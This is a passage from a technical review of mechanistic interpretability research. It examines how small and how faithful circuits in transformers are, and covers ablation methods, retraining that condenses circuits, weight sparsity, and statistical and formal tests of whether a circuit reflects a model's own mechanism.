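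Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Two separate subsets worked for 13 of the 15 questions with a logit difference below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a higher one. This pattern could arise simply because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5. If the difference is 1.8, any four neurons reverse the preference, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the difference is 3.8, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four. The group would then appear to have a common core only in the second case, even though each neuron has the same effect in both.

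The measurements fit this account fairly well. Adding up the effects of single neurons explained 84 to 90% of the variation between subsets, although their combined effect was smaller than the sum predicted. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the comparison exploratory. The questions also differed in ways other than the model's confidence. The test covers only the 12 selected neurons, so a question without separate subsets among them may still have some elsewhere in the model.

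An earlier experiment in the same study shows why zero ablation can give a misleading count of alternative circuits. Yavuz picked 12 neurons that affected how Qwen3 0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, and for 8 of 10 questions the group contained separate subsets that each produced at least half of this effect. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The subsets were therefore different ways to remove a nearly constant signal, and they don't show that the model has several ways to recall a capital.

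### When researchers can check every explanation

In a language model, researchers can't tell how many circuits their searches have missed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training networks small enough to check every candidate. They asked whether the usual tests would leave only one explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

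They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, because an interpreter has to decide which of a neuron's activation values count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron computes a + b, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "a or b" if 1 and 2 both count as 1, and "a and b" if only 2 does.

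Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. XOR, for example, can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which have different intermediate steps. To test whether an algorithm matched the network, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the answers. They tried two algorithms on the XOR network. Both matched perfectly, and each matched in more than one place in the network.

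This result is stronger than finding two circuits with the same accuracy, because it shows that several explanations can pass even tests that intervene on intermediate steps. It may apply less strongly to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so few cases could rule an explanation out, whereas IOI allows thousands of prompts with different names, places and word orders. But a language model also has far more possible circuits, too many to list.

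Méloux and colleagues don't think every explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a model's behaviour could accept any explanation that does so reliably. Someone who wants to know how the model works may need stricter tests or several independent kinds of evidence. The claim that a computation happens in a few particular places is a claim about how the model works. In the ten-part model, each of the ten one-part circuits predicts the right answer, but none shows that the computation happens in one place.

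## Can training make a circuit smaller, and is the computation then more concentrated?

All the searches described so far keep the model's weights fixed, so a better search can find a smaller circuit but can't change how the model does the task. Training can change that by changing the weights.

In the ten-part model, each part adds 0.4 to the logit difference, so no search will find a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 and fewer than nine parts. Training could raise one part's contribution to 4.0 and lower the others to zero. A one-part circuit would then be perfectly faithful, and the computation would be concentrated in that part. But this would be true only of the new model, since the original would still use ten parts.

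Training can also make a small circuit sufficient without concentrating the computation. Suppose training raises one part's contribution to 4.0 and leaves the other nine unchanged at a total of 3.6, while a later component caps the overall total at 4.0. The one-part circuit is again perfectly faithful, but the model still scores 3.6 without that part. Claims about a retrained model therefore require a removal test as well as a faithfulness test, and claims about the original model require separate evidence.

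### Circuit Condensation, step by step

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrains a model so that a smaller circuit is enough for one chosen behaviour. The method starts with every edge in place. It freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjust the model's own weight matrices. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank: EAP-IG scores every edge that is still in the circuit.
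2. Prune: the program cuts the 30% of edges with the lowest scores, using interchange ablation.
3. Retrain: the adapter trains for up to 500 steps to make the circuit's predictions match those of the original, complete model.
4. Accept or restore: the program keeps the cut if accuracy on the task stays within 0.05 of its starting value, both for the circuit and for the retrained model with all its edges. The retrained model must also predict general text nearly as well as before, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) at most 5% higher. Otherwise the program restores the last accepted circuit and adapter and tries a cut half as large, down to 5%.

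If the program started with 1,000 edges, three accepted rounds would leave 700, then 490, then 343. If the fourth cut failed, the program would return to 343 edges and try removing 15%, which would leave about 292.

The retraining step minimises the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions:

KL = sum over tokens t of [ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) ) ]

Here p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. If the original gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.09. Senthil Kumar chose the original's predictions as the training target instead of the correct answers because an adapter trained on answers could learn the task from scratch through the remaining edges. Matching the original's predictions makes this less likely, but it constrains only the outputs, not the steps that produce them.

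The edge counts in this study are not comparable with the earlier ones. Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges, whereas Hanna and colleagues' graph has 32,491. Hanna and colleagues' graph has more because it has three inputs for each of the 12 heads in an attention layer, while Senthil Kumar's has one input for the whole layer. One edge into an attention layer in Senthil Kumar's graph therefore stands for 36 edges in Hanna and colleagues' graph.

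### How much smaller the circuits become

Senthil Kumar tested four tasks on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The tasks were IOI, induction, subject-verb agreement and completing the documentation of a Python function. In 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model, the condensed circuit was smaller than the EAP-IG circuit from the original weights at comparable accuracy, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The table gives the average reduction for each task and the retrained model's median accuracy when intact, without the circuit's edges, and without the same number of random edges.

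| Task | Reduction in edges | Intact | Without the circuit | Without random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 18.2× | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| IOI | 17.7× | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Agreement | 5.1× | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Python documentation | 2.7× | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The circuits range from three edges for induction in Gemma 3 1B to nearly 2,000 for the Python task in Qwen3 0.6B. The two Gemma models raise the average reduction, which is 5.8-fold without them. This is partly because retraining slightly improved Gemma's predictions on general text, so the perplexity limit rarely stopped the pruning.

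Two controls show that the reduction depends on both pruning and retraining. When Senthil Kumar ran the same search without retraining, the circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. When the adapter trained without pruning, the effective number of edges sharing the attribution scores hardly changed, with a median of 0.99 times its starting value.

The gradual schedule also matters for the smallest circuits. At 16 edges or fewer, condensation kept a median accuracy of 0.965. Cutting to the same size in five stages gave 0.450, and cutting in one step gave 0.026, even though each of these cuts was followed by up to four times as much retraining as a normal round. Above 200 edges, cutting in five stages did about as well as the full procedure.

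The final size depends on the training method as well as the model. Senthil Kumar also tried learning the adapter and the choice of edges together. This gave no valid circuit at any tested setting in 20 of the 32 combinations, but for IOI in GPT-2 small it found one with 5 edges, while condensation stopped at 58. So 58 is not the fewest edges GPT-2 small can be trained to use for IOI, and it can't measure how concentrated IOI was in the original model.

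Small circuits make stricter checks practical. Nineteen of the 96 runs gave circuits with at most 13 edges, and Senthil Kumar tested every subset of their edges. Eleven of these circuits contained no smaller subset that met the accuracy requirement. Seven had one to three unnecessary edges, and the remaining one had 12 edges although three were enough. At least nine of the 11 minimal circuits come from the two Gemma models, so the result may not be typical. The test also covered only subsets of each circuit, with the adapter fixed, so a smaller circuit could still exist elsewhere in the model or after different training.

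### What the condensed circuit reveals about each model

The removal results in the table are good evidence that the retrained model depends on its small circuit. Accuracy on the induction and Python tasks falls to zero without the circuit's edges, so the rest of the model has no second route that can take over. The change is also specific to the chosen behaviour. After IOI was condensed, an ordinary EAP-IG search of the retrained model found IOI circuits a median of 16 times smaller than in the original, while the circuits for the other three tasks typically stayed the same size.

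The edge count leaves out both the computation inside heads and MLP blocks and the adapter, which changes weights throughout the model and has 2.36 million parameters in GPT-2 small. The retrained model performed no better than chance with every edge cut, so the adapter doesn't do the task on its own. But it may have moved computation from the missing edges into the remaining components.

Interchange ablation also makes the circuits smaller because it preserves the information that the two prompts share. In the induction task, the prompt repeats a pair of words A B several times and ends with A, while the matched prompt repeats A C instead. The cut edges can therefore still carry the information that a pair repeats and the position of the word after A. The three edges in Gemma 3 1B may do little more than determine which word the model copies.

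The failures under mean ablation fit this explanation, since averaging over many prompts loses some of that shared information. On the Python task, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma 3 1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 3B both had zero accuracy under mean ablation, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.92. Circuits from the original weights were about as fragile when they left out a similar share of the edges, so this weakness comes from cutting most of the graph and not only from retraining.

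The best evidence about the original model comes from comparing its edges with those of the condensed circuit. Senthil Kumar ranked the original model's edges with EAP-IG and took the smallest circuit that met the accuracy requirement. In the median case, this circuit contained every edge of the condensed circuit, but only 8% of the edges in a random set of the same size. Condensation therefore mostly keeps edges that already seemed important. But the weights around those edges have changed, so the same edge may now carry different information.

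The condensed circuit's outputs are also close to the original model's. It chose the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, with a KL divergence of 0.215. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the divergence was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for the circuit from the original weights. But this comparison favours condensation, because retraining minimises this divergence.

Senthil Kumar also used the circuits to predict the original model's mistakes. The score is the chance that a circuit's preference for the right answer is weaker on a random prompt the model gets wrong than on a random prompt it gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. The condensed circuits, which have few edges, scored 0.894, while circuits of the same size from the original weights scored 0.645. The full-size circuits from the original weights predicted the mistakes best, with a score of 0.981.

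In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues identified the roles of 26 heads in the IOI mechanism. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of those 26. An equally accurate circuit from the original weights has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. Condensation thus removed many heads without known roles, but the condensed circuit also lacks nine of the 26, including three of the eight backup name movers. Every stage of the published mechanism is present except the previous token heads. Induction heads normally depend on these, so the condensed circuit may rely more on the duplicate token heads, or it may use its induction heads differently.

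A further test suggests that retraining made the mechanism simpler. Senthil Kumar changed the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, and checked whether the answer changed as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. It did in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, 74% in the circuit from the original weights, and 65% in the original model. We would expect a faithful copy of the original model to score 65% too. Part of the difference comes from isolating a circuit, since the circuit from the original weights also scores above the full model. The rest may come from the new weights or from the smaller size.

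Retraining also made the models worse at predicting text outside the task. With all edges in place, their perplexity on Wikipedia text was a median of 9% higher than the original model's, and 1.7 times as high in the worst case. Their accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

Condensation changes a finished model for one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small transformers from scratch on Python code to have small circuits in general. They forced most weights to zero by keeping only the largest entries in every weight matrix after each training step. The matrices started dense, and the number of nonzero weights usually fell over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000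 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string, to match the one that opened it. In their circuits, a node was one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge was a single nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, they learned which nodes to keep while mean-ablating the others, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a given error. When they compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges.

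The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 edges, but it connects an early layer to a much later one. In the first MLP block, one neuron signals that an opening quotation mark is present and another signals whether it is single or double. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

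At a fixed total number of parameters, models with sparser weights had simpler circuits but made worse predictions. Larger models improved both circuit simplicity and prediction, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely to match the most capable models.

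They also have preliminary evidence about ordinary models. They trained a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They then changed the sparse model's channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This shows that the dense model has a direction that affects the choice, but not that its circuit is similar in size to the sparse model's.

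Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, encouraged a different kind of sparsity in a model with about 3 million parameters, trained on children's stories. During training, the model had to predict each text twice, once normally and once with only a few selected neurons and heads active. After they removed the selection mechanism, ACDC found more localised IOI circuits than in an ordinary model, although the activations overall had become less sparse. They used the same ACDC threshold for every model, so some of the difference in circuit size could reflect weaker individual effects or less faithful circuits.

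### Small, readable and possibly wrong

A circuit can be small and easy to read but still misrepresent the model, because the search may have found a set of deletions that happens to give the right answer. Suppose we add two parts to the ten-part model. Part P raises the logit difference by 3 and part N lowers it by 3, so they cancel and the total remains 4.0. A search that requires a faithfulness of 0.9 can keep P and two of the original parts and delete everything else, including N. This three-part circuit scores 3 + 0.8 = 3.8, a faithfulness of 0.95. A circuit made only from the parts that produce the answer in the intact model would need nine of them to reach 0.9.

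Layer normalisation can also help the search find a small circuit. The rescaling that accounted for some self-repair is slight when one head is missing, but deleting almost the whole network can shrink the residual stream severalfold. If it shrinks to a fifth of its length, the final layer normalisation makes the remaining contributions five times as large. Two parts that each add 0.4 could then produce the full difference of 4.0.

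Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation isn't a perfect test. They say that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations throughout the model with others that should be equivalent if the proposed explanation is correct. As further evidence, they found that ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the tasks.

Gao and colleagues also used the circuit to predict errors on another task, in which the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. The complete model failed on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. A circuit that worked only because of lucky deletions would be unlikely to predict this. But they interpreted circuits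 in this detail for only three tasks, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, so this evidence doesn't cover the 16-fold average.

Experimenters can detect cancellation by leaving some of the excluded parts switched on, chosen at random or by an adversary trying to make the circuit fail. In the example, leaving N on lowers the three-part circuit's score from 3.8 to 0.8. But the test can be too strict. A circuit with all ten original parts would also fail, because leaving N on without P lowers its score from 4 to 1. Only a circuit that includes both P and N can pass, and experimenters may disagree about whether two parts that always cancel belong to the mechanism.

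### Pruned vision models become modular but not simpler

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, used a stricter search to test whether removing weights from a trained model also makes its circuits smaller. Zhang studied vision transformers, which classify images by processing image patches much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, mostly with Wanda, which deletes the weights with the smallest product of weight and input, and then trained most of the models further to recover accuracy.

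The search looked for the nodes that reproduce the model's decision on one class of image, such as alligators. It differed from Gao and colleagues' search in three ways:

- The circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. A circuit trained on correct labels can use a rule that the model doesn't use.
- Each layer normalisation had to divide by at least the number it used in the full model, so deleting nodes couldn't amplify the rest.
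- Zhang compared circuits only after trimming them to the same level of agreement with their own models.

The second rule strongly affected the comparison. Without it, chance-corrected agreement (1 is perfect) fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the original model's circuits, but only from 0.74 to about 0.70 for those of the models with 90% of their weights pruned. The pruned models' circuits would therefore have looked smaller than the original's. However, none of the three rules prevents cancellation, because the search still mean-ablated a fixed set of nodes.

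These results are for Wanda pruning followed by training on labels. The modularity gap measures how much more cleanly the weights divide into separate groups than randomly shuffled weights do.

| Model | Modularity gap | Nodes in an average circuit | Circuit's share of the surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% of weights removed | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

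Pruning made the weights much more modular but made the circuits slightly larger. Further training without pruning increased circuit size by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58 points. The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the original's, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models.

A restoration test suggests that the original model's circuits contain what each class depends on. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without further training, then put back only the removed weights inside a class's circuit. With the Wanda pruning method, this undid 93% of the total damage to the classes' probabilities. Putting back the same number of weights in other classes' circuits, or between random nodes, undid at most 42%.

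This result raises a question about the 16-fold reduction in weight-sparse language models, because Gao and colleagues also count individual weights. For the same number of nodes, a circuit will have fewer edges in a model with fewer weights per node. Comparing node counts instead, with Zhang's rules for layer normalisation and matched agreement, would show how much of the reduction remains.

Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already organised. Condensation shows that circuits can also shrink after ordinary training, if further training rewards small circuits. Wanda has no such reward, since its criterion for choosing weights doesn't depend on any particular class. The experiments also differ in model type, task and the unit counted, so they don't isolate the cause.

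### Fewer connections between tokens

Making attention sparse after ordinary training can also shrink circuits. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added an on-off gate to every connection by which an attention head moves information from one token to another. They then trained the model further to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping its prediction error below a target. The pressure to close gates increased when the error was below the target and decreased when it was above.

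GPT-2 kept 0.22% of these connections and OLMo 7B kept 0.44%. In a 64-token text, 0.22% is fewer than ten open connections per head. The prediction error rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo.

The training did not target any particular task, but circuits for specific tasks became smaller too. In the sparse models, the circuits that explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components. Draye and colleagues based their main results on importance scores from single prompts, and for each model they reported whichever of zero and mean ablation gave the smaller circuits. They found largely similar results with scores averaged over many prompts.

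Draye and colleagues think their results suggest that much of attention's computation is redundant. Their evidence shows that a retrained model can predict text almost as well with few connections, but not that the original model had no use for the others. They note that forcing a trained model to keep only a few connections per token breaks its performance, so the retraining must have moved some of the computation to the connections that remained.

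### Does ordinary fine-tuning spread or concentrate a behaviour?

Training that doesn't aim for small circuits can also change how widely a behaviour is spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025; not the Zhang who wrote the vision study) compared four pairs of language models with about 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. One model in each pair had been trained on worked examples, and the other had also been trained afterwards with rewards or preferences. They estimated the effect of every edge with a version of EAP, using only problems that both models solved.

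After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the edges' estimated effects were mostly larger and less concentrated. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values stand out from the rest. For the DeepSeek-Math pair, it fell from 311 to 189, using the first part of each answer up to 30% of the average length. There were exceptions, such as the Mistral pair on the shortest excerpts, where it rose from 422 to 528. The pair trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons between answers, showed no consistent pattern. But only one of the four pairs used DPO, so the cause could be that pair's original model rather than the training method.

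Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes the flow of information more redundant and more flexible. Their measurements support the claim that estimated effects are spread more widely, but they don't establish redundancy, because the edges involved could all be necessary. They didn't isolate a circuit and test whether it could solve the problems. Each model was also processing its own written answer, so part of the difference between models may come from the text.

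Senthil Kumar found the opposite tendency on short tasks. Training on correct answers reduced the effective number of edges that share the attribution scores in 23 of 32 combinations, and the median across all combinations was 0.76 of the original value. An EAP-IG search found circuits about half as large as in the original models, but still 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones. This training raised perplexity on general text by 37%, well above the limit that condensation allows.

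His reinforcement learning trials were inconclusive because the models earned almost no rewards on some tasks and nearly all the available rewards on others, which left little to learn from. With REINFORCE, a simple method, the effective number of edges rose to 1.88 times its original value, but accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.49 and perplexity rose more than 6,000-fold. Attribution scores can therefore also spread out because training has damaged the model.

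## How can one test whether a small circuit reflects the model's own mechanism?

A faithful circuit may do the task in a way that the full model doesn't. The three-edge IOI circuit, which probably counts names, may be an example. A researcher should check six conditions before concluding that a small circuit is the model's own mechanism.

| Condition | Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
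| The circuit does better than chance | Compare it with many random circuits of equal size | Almost any set of that size would do |
| The model depends on it | Remove it from the full model | The model has another route |
| The circuit and the model break in the same way | Remove the same parts from both and compare | The circuit lacks a backup or some other part |
| It holds outside the search | Keep it fixed, then change the prompts and the ablation | The search fitted it to one set of prompts or one ablation |
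| Its internal values mean what the explanation claims | Swap a value between prompts and predict the new answer | The proposed algorithm is wrong |
| It makes the model's mistakes | Test it on prompts the model gets wrong | The circuit solves the task in its own way |

Comparing outputs alone can't replace these tests, however many prompts we use. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with two small networks of noisy units. In one network the units feed back into each other, and in the other they pass information along a chain. Two steps after the input, both networks produce each output with the same probability, so no number of trials that record only the output at that step can tell them apart. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials.

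### Which published circuits pass?

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two come from transformers compiled from programs, one that outputs the share of the letter x (the letter-counting model described earlier) and one that reverses a sequence. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models. The induction and Python documentation circuits are from toy transformers, while the IOI circuit and the "greater-than" circuit, which completes a span of years, are from GPT-2 small.

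The equivalence test checks whether the circuit or the full model scores higher on each prompt. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher on about half the prompts, and the circuit passes if it does so on 40 to 60% of them. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 2 above on half the prompts and 2 below on the rest passes.

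The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores still correlate with the full model's scores across prompts. If they do, the rest of the model still contains information about the task. This test should detect when a circuit includes only one head of an OR gate.

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues estimated how much removing an unnecessary edge typically changes a circuit's score. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in score, repeating this 10,000 times for each GPT-2 circuit and 1,000 times for the others. They counted an edge of the original circuit as necessary if removing it changed the score more than 90% of the random removals did.

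| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Share of the letter x (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Passing the first two tests means only that they detected no difference, and they could miss a real one if there are too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

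Both GPT-2 circuits, IOI and greater-than, fail all three tests, but they still outperform large random circuits. Shi and colleagues built random circuits by adding paths from the input to the logits until each circuit reached a given size. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two hand-found circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

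Such large random circuits are easy to beat, because a random circuit can fail by missing a single essential edge. If a task needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that it keeps all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. A small circuit that does the task differently from the model would also beat these random circuits. The comparison rules out luck but doesn't establish that the circuit is the model's mechanism.

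Removing any of the four hand-found circuits did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. But such figures can be misleading. Under interchange ablation, removing only the IOI or greater-than circuit changed the model's scores more than ablating the entire model. This didn't happen under zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues suspect an artefact of the prompts. Ablating everything may leave the model scoring the right and wrong answers about equally, while removing only the circuit may make it score the wrong answer higher, which is a larger change from the original. A removal test should therefore report the logit difference itself as well as the distance from the original score.

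Shi and colleagues could also delete about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, without making either circuit less faithful. The published greater-than circuit therefore has about twice as many edges as the task needs.

### Recovering circuits that are already known

Researchers know the true circuit in a compiled transformer, so they can check whether a search method finds it. Search methods can recover this circuit perfectly, as they did for the letter-counting model. But compiled models are tiny and unlikely to contain the backups and opposing heads that training produces, so success on them is only a minimum requirement for a search method.

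Hand-found circuits are a less reliable standard for judging discovery methods. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) calculate how much of each activation comes from a chosen earlier component, and rank heads by this measure. Their rankings had an average ROC AUC of 97% on the IOI, greater-than and Python documentation tasks, where ROC AUC is the chance that a head from the hand-found circuit ranks above a head outside it. However, two of these three circuits fail all of Shi and colleagues' ideal tests, and the third passes only one. A method that correctly left out the circuits' unnecessary parts would get a lower score.

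Large circuits also recover known heads too easily. *MechRL* trains a program to prune GPT-2 small and applies it to seven behaviours not used in its training. For the six behaviours with published heads, its circuits contained 42 of the 44 heads. The smallest of these circuits had 480 edges. In Hanna and colleagues' graph, every head has at least 412 edges going in or out, so a random set of 480 edges has a 99.8% chance of including at least one edge of any given head. If one edge is enough for a head to count as recovered, random circuits would do about as well.

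The other two checks in *MechRL* are more informative. Removing the circuit left the score between −0.05 and 0.04 on all seven tasks, and random circuits of equal size scored 0.00. These results are good evidence that the particular edges matter, although the study used only twenty pairs of prompts per behaviour.

### Repeating the search with other prompts

If a search returns a different circuit for every sample of prompts, we can't use it to tell which edges the model uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much each edge's effect varies across IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of the exact effects was often close to half of their average. For effects estimated by EAP, it often exceeded the average.

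They then repeated whole searches for IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.561, measured as a share of the combined edges, means that two circuits of 100 edges have about 72 in common. New prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did. This may be partly because a sample drawn with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them, so it behaves like a smaller dataset. The last row also covers fewer tasks, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the agreement circuits' predictions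 differed from the model's on about three quarters of prompts, so leaving this task out probably lowered the row's average.

The search settings mattered even more in some cases. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama, seven variants of the search gave circuits with 3 to 12 edges. One variant's nine-edge circuit shared only one edge with the six-edge median circuit. But all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability doesn't show that faithful circuits would be equally unstable.

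Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers always report overlap and error under resampling. This is sensible, but low overlap alone doesn't refute a mechanism. The copying circuits in Pythia, for example, differed in most of their edges but relied on the same heads. Méloux and colleagues accept that their measure could miss a stable core because it treats all edges as equally important.

A researcher should test one fixed circuit on new prompts to see whether its success generalises, and separately repeat the search to see which of the circuit's parts reappear.

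### Proofs over a range of inputs

Testing a circuit on individual prompts always leaves other prompts untested. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verification software to cover a continuous range of inputs at once. The method joins the network to a copy of the circuit, and the software tries to prove that no input in the range makes the two outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. A second version of the method keeps the input fixed and varies the ablation, letting the excluded parts take any values that inputs in the range could produce.

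Hadad and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. Only 10 to 47% of the circuits found in the usual way, by checking sampled inputs, held throughout the input range, depending on the dataset. Between 33 and 63% of those found with zero or mean ablation held throughout the range of ablation values. Circuits proven to hold throughout the input range were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, but finding one took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

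They did not test language models, which are far too large for current verification software. A range of pixel values also has no exact counterpart in text, where prompts differ by whole words. The proofs about ablation might carry over better to language models, because their activations are continuous too.

### Four grades of minimality

The same study distinguishes four meanings of "minimal", using an invented network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute

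v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2

v6 = 0

The output is the XOR of all six. XORing two equal values gives 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is always x2. A removed part counts as 0.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is necessary | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | v1, v2, v3 |
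| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it works | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit anywhere in the network works | v1 |

A search that deletes parts one at a time until no single part can be removed guarantees only local minimality. It could stop at a circuit of three parts even though deleting two of them together would leave a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass of such a search reaches subset-minimality, meaning that no smaller circuit within the result is faithful, if adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit. This condition can fail in language models under the usual ablations, because adding a head that pushes against the answer may lower the score. The condition holds if a circuit counts as faithful only when it works for a wide enough range of ablation values, including every mixture of values from different inputs.

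To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal breaks every circuit, so every working circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. If the smallest blocking sets are {a} and {b, c}, the smallest circuit has two parts, a with either b or c. They searched only for blocking sets with up to three parts, which gives a lower bound on circuit size. Some of their circuits reached this bound.

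Even the highest grade doesn't identify the mechanism. In the example, the circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} share no parts, but each gives the right output alone, and removing either from the network makes the output always 0. The parts outside each circuit also cancel out, so the circuit and the network agree whenever we remove the same parts from both. Both circuits therefore pass the removal and completeness tests.

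A small circuit such as {v1} fails if one excluded part stays on without its partner. With v2 left on, {v1} outputs x1 XOR x2 instead of x2. To work whichever excluded parts stay on, a circuit has to include all of v1 to v5, which is the example with the lowest grade. A proof that a circuit is as small as possible only concerns which parts are sufficient, and the network may still use others.

### Internal values and mistakes

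A test of internal values should make a change for which competing explanations predict different answers, such as setting only p to 0 in the transcoder example. Several explanations may still fit the result, as they did in the tiny XOR networks, so passing one swap test doesn't prove that the model uses a particular algorithm.

Researchers can also check whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model, but overall agreement does not show this. If a model answers 990 of 1,000 prompts correctly, a circuit that answers all of them correctly agrees with it on 99% of prompts but reproduces none of its ten mistakes. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for the prompts the model gets wrong, and include enough difficult prompts to produce such mistakes. They should also compare this agreement with chance, because a circuit that guesses between two possible answers will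 match about half of the mistakes.

### How many heads carry the answer?

He and colleagues combine a test of internal values with a definition of circuit size. In the IOI version, they run a model on a base prompt whose answer is "Mary" and on a donor prompt in which "Mary" is the repeated name. At the last token of the base prompt, they replace the outputs of a set of attention heads with the same heads' outputs from the donor prompt. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers the donor's answer. Circuit size is then

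M(τ) = the smallest number of heads whose swap succeeds on more than a share τ of prompt pairs

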